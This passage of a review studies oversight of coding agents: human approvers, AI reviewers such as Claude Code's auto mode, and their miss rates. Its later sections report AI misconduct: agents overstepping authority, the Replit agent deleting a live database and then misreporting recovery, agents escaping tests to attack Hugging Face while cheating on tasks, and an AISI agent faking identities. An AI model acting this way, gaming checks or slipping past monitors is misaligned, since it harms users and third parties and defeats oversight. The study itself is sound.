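After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group did about equally well before and after AI. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below this interval, so a lasting decline of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

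Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary change of habit. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Someone who oversees agents every day is more like the Polish doctors, because they are still using AI.

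Other results are mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies, but it covered only six endoscopists. The evidence so far supports the rare-target effect much more strongly than permanent loss of skill as a reason to expect weak human checks.

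### When people and AI decide together

If people check AI output badly, adding a person could lead to worse decisions than the AI system would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

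| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically different from zero) |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In one experiment, an AI system alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with AI advice. In identifying birds in pictures, the AI system alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, much as an approver does. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more human checks will resemble the hotel review task, where people with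 AI advice did worse than the AI system alone.

Later studies have not reversed this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the loss might be fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original, and finds a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations still beat people alone, by 0.53. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, and AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, with small human audits at each stage.

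Poor experimental design may explain some of the loss. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the original analysis and found only ten in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI system. When participants saw the AI system's explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although this estimate comes from 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

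All these figures are averages over ordinary cases. A person who turns several right answers into wrong ones may still be worth having if they also stop one disaster, because the inequality weights each mistake by the harm it does. The comparison with AI alone also assumes the AI system is trying to give the right answer.

### Does overseeing an agent degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into one argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Its user, who is also trying to get their own work done, falls back on quick judgments, such as whether the agent's summary sounds right. Since the agent now does the work, the user gets less practice at it and understands it less well, so their check of the next request is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers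 may train later systems on these careless approvals, which would reward agents for output that is easy to approve.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from different settings. The colonoscopy studies concern doctors who use AI as an aid, and the rare-target studies concern people who search images. Using an agent and overseeing it are also different activities, even if the same person does both. Programmers who let an agent write all their code might lose skill without reviewing anything, and careful review could preserve some of that skill. The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why today's working arrangements weaken human checks than as a claim about oversight in general. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since they think better arrangements would help.

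### Which remedies work

Planting errors is the remedy with the best evidence. The person who runs the check inserts known mistakes into the agent's output and sees whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

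Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two kinds of rare target. With planted targets mixed in, they found 75.6% of the real ones, compared with 68.0% without, and false alarms did not increase. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, but did not search more thoroughly. In a separate experiment with 160 students, the benefit was larger for targets planted more often, and students got no better at finding a target that the experimenters never planted.

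Planted errors therefore work best against dangers that somebody has already thought of. They would do little against an agent that deliberately exploits the gaps in its reviewer's checks. They also take up time, and in the 32-person experiment planted targets made up a quarter of the trials. Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier set of experiments tested seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms.

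*Recording one's own view first* is a remedy for anchoring. For example, the programmer would write down which folders are safe to remove before seeing which one the agent wants to delete. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose 2021 experiment Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that designs that force people to think before accepting an AI system's answer can reduce overreliance. But users may like such designs less. This remedy also makes the person do part of the agent's work, so it suits a few important decisions better than a stream of prompts.

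In *batch review*, the agent finishes a meaningful piece of work and then presents all its changes together. This interrupts the reviewer less and lets them see how the actions fit together, but Mitchell and colleagues report no measured effect on the catch rate. Research on visual search suggests a way to improve it. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the rare-target effect disappeared when people picked the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. A reviewer could likewise pick the most suspicious action in each batch. But the effect returned when researchers then asked people whether their pick was a target, so a second reviewer might have to decide whether the chosen action is a problem.

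Mitchell and colleagues base their case for task rotation and regular breaks on older research into boredom and vigilance, not on tests with people who oversee agents. Breaks should help if wandering attention causes many of the misses, but they won't change a reviewer's belief that danger is rare. Regular practice without AI, which the World Economic Forum compares with pilots flying without autopilot, addresses loss of skill. The Norwegian results give this practice some indirect support, because those doctors did as well as before once they were working unaided.

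### Whether people will adapt, or better tools will be enough

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people will learn to work with agents as they learned to use search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

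Experienced Claude Code users have shifted from approving each action to interrupting the agent, which is some evidence that people adapt. But the rare-target studies are stronger evidence against the objection than the comparison with search engines is, because radiologists and security officers have had years to adapt to rare targets and still miss them. People can probably learn which routine mistakes an agent makes because they see those mistakes often, but they get far less practice with the rare, serious ones.

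Another objection is that the tools are at fault, and that clearer explanations and fuller logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but reply that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or bias people's judgment by anchoring it, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The results of Berger and colleagues partly support this, since explanations were associated with better decisions only where people also learned whether they had been right.

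That kind of feedback is hard to give on an agent's actions, because nobody may know for months whether an approved deletion did any harm. It can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-target effect was larger when people got feedback after every trial, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. With such feedback, a reviewer may therefore learn how far to trust an agent on common mistakes but become more likely to miss a rare one.

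## AI reviewers in place of human approvers

An AI reviewer is an AI model that approves or blocks another AI system's actions in place of a person. If people approve actions badly when requests keep coming and nearly all are harmless, a company can use an AI reviewer instead, because it doesn't get bored. Claude Code's *auto mode* uses one, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer in Codex, its coding agent.

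### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the AI reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, such as always allowing a certain test command. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, except for a few protected files. Developers usually keep old versions of project files, so they can inspect and reverse these edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer.

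The reviewer starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning in writing before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second review cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Given the folder example's figures for loss and benefit, the second review is worth adding only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 actions are dangerous.

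The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes tool output, where an outsider may have hidden hostile instructions. When Anthropic put this material back, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

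However, the reviewer often lacks information that the agent has found. In the folder example, it receives a request to free up disk space and a command to delete a folder, but not the folder's contents. The default rules partly make up for this by treating whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised and by blocking the permanent deletion of files that existed before the session. The reviewer would therefore probably stop the deletion, even without the information that the folder held customer records.

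After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end at either limit because there was nobody to ask. Under the current rules, the run continues, but the blocked action still doesn't happen.

### The reviewer in Codex

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent reviews requests to exceed these limits, and that actions the sandbox permits need no review.

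| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading and edits to project files | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Reviewer sees tool output | No | Yes |
| Reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Limit on blocked actions | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

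The Codex reviewer can check where the agent found a file name and can look up information itself. But it also reads the agent's justifications for its actions and any hostile text in the tool output, which Claude Code's reviewer mostly does not read.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Instead, an AI reviewer approved 713 and blocked 7. After four of those blocks the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

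This reviewer approves 99% of requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do, so only tests on requests known to be dangerous can show whether it catches them. The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and that it isn't a defence against scheming, in which an AI system hides misaligned aims while it waits for a chance to act on them. Such a system could make requests that look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

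### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between its AI reviewer and people. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

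The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the AI reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the AI reviewer would have cut misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their decisions had been unrelated to the reviewer's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

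For the folder, adding a person with this record alongside the AI reviewer would prevent about $1.14 of expected loss per deletion, but the person's check costs $3.99. Adding the person would save money only if a wrong deletion cost more than about $70,000.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline fits the research on repetition and rare dangers, but fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and the AI reviewer. Breaks and task rotation might bring tired approvers back to 17%, which is still far below the AI reviewer's 89%.

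### Does the result hold outside the experiment?

Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and someone protecting their own project has more to lose and knows better which commands are normal there. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The planted commands may also have been easier for the AI reviewer to catch, because it compares each action with what the user asked for, and a command unrelated to the task should stand out. A real agent's overreach grows out of the task and can look like sensible problem-solving. The 17% miss rate from March is based on 52 real cases of this kind, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

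Those 52 cases also show that people can catch things the AI reviewer misses. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, the reviewer might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, when the user would know at once that they had not meant that.

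Evidence from ordinary use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

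Flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe.

People also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Serious harm is most likely in those sessions, so this habit could lead to a higher rate of serious harm under manual approval even if the AI reviewer were no better than a person.

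The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that an AI reviewer catches far more of the obvious dangers than a typical person clicking through prompts. How well people check depends heavily on what they are approving. Claude Code's users, for example, reject plans far more often than single actions. Plans arrive less often than commands, and users can more easily connect them with what they want.

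A careful human reviewer would do better than the testers, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a human reviewer would have to catch nine in ten of the planted commands to match the AI reviewer, and people in the studies of rare targets often found a much smaller share of them.

Without an AI reviewer, many users would have almost no check on the agent. Many already ran Claude Code with permission checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands without asking, and many of these rules let the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so its AI reviewer checks commands that would otherwise run unchecked.

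An AI reviewer also increases autonomy, which could offset some of the safety gain. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions, and Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at adopting companies deliver about 25% more code changes. In the experiment, people let through about eight times the share of dangerous commands that the AI reviewer did, so agents would have to propose about eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel that advantage. An extra 25% of similar work is far too small an increase to do this, but the margin would shrink if people also started giving agents tasks where a mistake does more harm.

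### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired outsiders to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

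Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in a file to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review.

Almost all of this protection came from Anthropic's agents themselves rather than the reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer. When Codex had full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version. The software developer Willison (2026) would like to believe Anthropic's result but wants more independent confirmation.

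### When the request is unclear

The least favourable evidence comes from independent researchers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that made the user's aim clear but left some limits unclear, such as which items the request covered or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers judged 253 actions that changed something, and found that auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far.

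Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checked 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows automatically. But even on the 160 actions it did check, its decisions were no better than chance. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues built the tasks to be difficult, and they point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different kind of work. They also ran the test in April, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. Still, a better model would solve only part of the problem. In the off-switch game, a robot gains from asking because the human knows something the robot doesn't. If a programmer says "clean up the old files", an AI reviewer that reads only her message and the agent's commands doesn't know which files she means, however capable it is. It can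 notice that the request is unclear, but then the useful response is to ask her.

### When agent and reviewer share a blind spot

An AI reviewer may also miss a danger for the same reason the agent did. Claude Code's reviewer runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, which is in the same model family as the agent. The experiment with planted commands couldn't reveal this problem, because the agent had not chosen those commands.

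Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in AI models that answer questions or grade work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike if the models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the extra agreement that comes from being right more often.

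Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the judges always err together. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges with correlation ρ, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same result. Under this formula, adding more such judges could never provide more information than 1/0.21, or about five, independent ones.

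The same correlation between an agent and its reviewer would do more damage than it appears to. Let a be the share of risky situations in which the agent fails to see the danger, and m the reviewer's average miss rate. When the agent has failed to see a danger, the reviewer misses it with probability

m + ρ·√(m(1 − m)(1 − a)/a)

With m at 11%, a at 5% and ρ at 0.21, the reviewer would miss about 40% of the agent's own mistakes, although it misses only 11% of planted dangers. If the agent fails to see 20% of dangers rather than 5%, the reviewer would miss about 24% of its mistakes. So if the correlation stays the same, a better agent makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

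These figures are illustrative, since the 0.21 was not chosen to describe coding agents. The reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach, which suggests a smaller effect. But the sample includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it would leave out any danger that the agent, the reviewer and the user all missed.

A model can overlook even a large mistake of its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set up one experiment so badly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

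Models may also be too lenient when they judge their own work, but a separate reviewer should reduce this. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* found that the effect was strongest when a model rated an action it had just generated. Claude Code and Codex both give the decision to a separate model call, and Claude Code also withholds the agent's arguments. Neither measure helps if the reviewer has the same knowledge gap as the agent.

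A reviewer from another developer might miss different things. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) showed that this setup is technically possible by running Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. But the benefit is probably limited. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and models built specifically to make decisions made many of the same errors, even with each vendor's higher-tier model. Some of those shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

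### Which actions still reach a person

Auto mode sends an action to a person after the AI reviewer has blocked several, so people mostly see dangers that the reviewer has already recognised. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the AI reviewer blocked, or 85%. If users treated auto mode's prompts the same way, they would approve most of the blocked actions. They will probably take more care, because these prompts are rare and follow a warning. But the 116 commands that the AI reviewer wrongly allowed would never have reached a person.

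To find those misses, someone has to look at actions that the reviewer approved. A company could have people inspect a random sample, which would also show how often the reviewer is wrong in ordinary use. Some users instead keep the decision on certain kinds of action for themselves. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. These rules involve a person even when the AI reviewer would approve the action, and they interrupt people far less often than a prompt for every command.

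## How unchecked agents fail and how errors spread

Suppose the coding agent deletes the folder of customer records and neither a person nor an AI reviewer stops it. There are four possible causes:

- **Overreach.** The programmer asked for disk space, and the agent, in a genuine attempt to help, deletes something she never agreed to lose.
- **An honest mistake.** The agent takes the folder for a temporary copy.
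- **Hijacking.** An outsider has hidden an instruction to delete the folder in a file that the agent read.
- **Misaligned aims.** The agent pursues something that neither its user nor its developer intended, such as removing the evidence of an earlier failure.

A check that blocks the deletion helps in all four cases, but how the agent responds depends on the cause. An agent that made a mistake will usually accept a correction, while one with something to hide may look for a route that nobody checks. In March 2026 Anthropic, which uses the same four categories, wrote that it did not see misaligned aims in practice, but incidents that summer made this claim harder to defend.

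### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures overreach, in which an agent does something its user has not authorised. The paper collects 44 real cases and expands them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, a user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success.

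Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents tasks that could always be finished without exceeding their authority, but no technical barrier stopped the agents from exceeding it. They ran every task in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In each harness they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

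| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Best and worst of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overstepping would, or would not, do direct harm | 17.9% and 20.8% (not a significant difference) |
| Planted malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

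More capable agents were not more restrained. Three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, and completion rate did not correlate with overreach across configurations. Ordinary pressures made agents misbehave more often than planted instructions did, so defences against hijacking would miss much of the problem.

Asking the user was associated with less overreach, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. But they did not assign which agents would ask, and agents that ask may be more careful anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a tired person would not do.

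The everyday rate per task could be much lower than 19.2%, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that had already tempted agents to overstep. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents on harmless requests, but it too searched for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour. Longer work could raise the rate, since the runs in Zhang and colleagues' study had a five-minute limit.

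Telling an agent its limits greatly reduces overreach in short tests. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user permitted. Removing the statement raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%. They treat this as a measurement problem, because an agent that follows a written list of permissions is not inferring what its user wants. The list is still useful to a user who can foresee the limits, provided the agent keeps following them.

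### Two deletions

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent had earlier made up data and test results, and that after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

The system lacked an approval step that the agent could not skip, and the user's restriction existed only as text in the conversation. A permission setting that blocked deletion, or a separate copy of the database for development, would have prevented the loss without requiring anyone's attention. Someone reviewing an agent's work should also inspect the system itself, because a user who relied on this agent's false report would have given up on recoverable data.

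In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting emails without her approval, apparently because it lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its working memory.

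Yue noticed the deletions because she was watching, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer, the only place she could stop it. Withholding permission to delete would again have been more reliable than an instruction, and a working remote stop would have limited the damage. Stopping the agent protected the remaining mail but did not restore what it had already deleted.

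*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 81 real incidents involving AI agents. In 45 of them, the agent had less autonomy, and control mostly failed within the interaction the user relied on to instruct it. In the other 36, the agent worked without input at each step, so the user had fewer chances to intervene before its actions took effect.

### Agents that reached outside systems

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Chinese company Moonshot, all disclosed within about three weeks in July and August 2026. All happened during tests, and several testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

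In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but continued because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

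A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Passing on the May warning might have prevented the attack. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, relying substantially on AI-based defences. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI then stopped the tests and isolated the model mainly responsible. By then, agents had copied some private test data to a public page, and there is no reliable way to recall data once it is published.

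The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm providing the test environment. They therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another considered that possibility but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped.

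The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything before the review in July. Nobody monitored the runs live or had verified that the environment was closed. People could not realistically have approved every step of 141,006 runs, but one person checking the connection before testing began would have covered thousands of them.

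In 10 of 122 test runs at AISI, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, 19 in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Three days after the behaviour began, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They later worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Live monitoring of the tests could have stopped the agents sooner.

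The volunteer's refusal is a good example of a human check that worked. A person reviewing one unfamiliar contribution to their own project has more reason to be suspicious than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. Still, AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

### Which causes the incidents support

Overreach and honest mistakes explain the two deletions well. The evidence on hijacking comes mainly from tests, but the AISI agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI tools, so one agent may hijack another.

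Misaligned aims are the disputed category of failure. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. The models had interpreted evidence to fit what they already believed (motivated reasoning) and had shown a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, while the version without that training did not behave as badly. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make a model's eagerness to finish a task more dangerous.

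These are cases of misalignment in the ordinary sense, but the agents mostly pursued the tasks they were given, not a long-term aim of their own. Some OpenAI agents came closest to being an exception when they stopped working on their tasks and gathered access and passwords for the group.

Published incidents are also a poor guide to how common each cause is. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew for many months before the case became public that its agents had taken over an old wiki. METR has documented dozens of other incidents and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, wants companies to investigate what drove the worst of them. An agent that was scheming successfully would produce no incident, so the absence of such agents from published incidents is only weak evidence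 that they don't exist.

### Why failures cluster

An agent acts on the results of its earlier steps, so one error can lead to another. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to open a file in the wrong location after its own search had found the right location. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had seen that step in the code.

They model this with a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for aftershocks. In its simplest form, the rate of incidents at time t is

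λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, and φ is the extra risk that an incident adds, which fades with time. If each incident triggers n others on average, with n below 1, the average total, including the first incident, is 1/(1 − n). That is two incidents when n is 0.5 and five when n is 0.8. A check that catches the first error also prevents the errors that would have followed from it, so it prevents more damage than the first error alone would cause.

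To see whether real agents behave like this, Yan and colleagues examined 163 recorded coding sessions containing 161 errors. They fitted one model that used the history of errors and one that did not, then compared them on 78 sessions held out for testing. The model with history predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). That is an average of about 21% higher likelihood per error across the 52 errors in those sessions. The model with history also did better on a second dataset of 9,017 decisions by agents under conflicting goals.

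The gain is modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, and they chose the larger test set after earlier experiments with the model. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Some sessions may involve harder tasks, which produce errors throughout. In that case, a recent error is still a good reason to pay attention, but correcting it would do less to prevent later ones.

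### When a person should take over and hand back

A warning sign raises the probability that the next action is dangerous, so a check that wasn't worthwhile before can temporarily become so. For the folder, checking is worthwhile when more than about 1 deletion in 3,000 is dangerous. Suppose the usual risk is 1 in 10,000, rises tenfold after an error, and the extra risk then halves every ten minutes. The programmer should check deletions for about 20 minutes after the error and then leave the agent alone again.

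Yan and colleagues develop a fuller version for a simulated project in which either a person directs the work with AI help or an agent runs it alone. Each switch between the two carries a penalty, which discourages switching after every small fluctuation. A policy trained by trial and error learned to push for human control after incidents and check carefully at first, then check less and push for a return to autonomy as time passed without further incidents. The policy may keep the person in charge even after the project looks healthy again, because the risk from recent incidents has not yet faded.

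This policy scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout, but how much it relied on the person depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in charge, the person directed the project 0.9% of the time if incidents triggered others at half the baseline strength, and 73.6% of the time at 1.5 times the baseline strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the person's share of time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%, and incidents rose.

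The simulation assumes that human checking weakens the chain of errors and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. The second assumption was far from true in the laboratory incidents, some of which went unnoticed for months, and a takeover rule doesn't help with an error that nobody has found. The rule also governs gradual changes in supervision, and Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may require an immediate override.

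### How cheating spreads between agents

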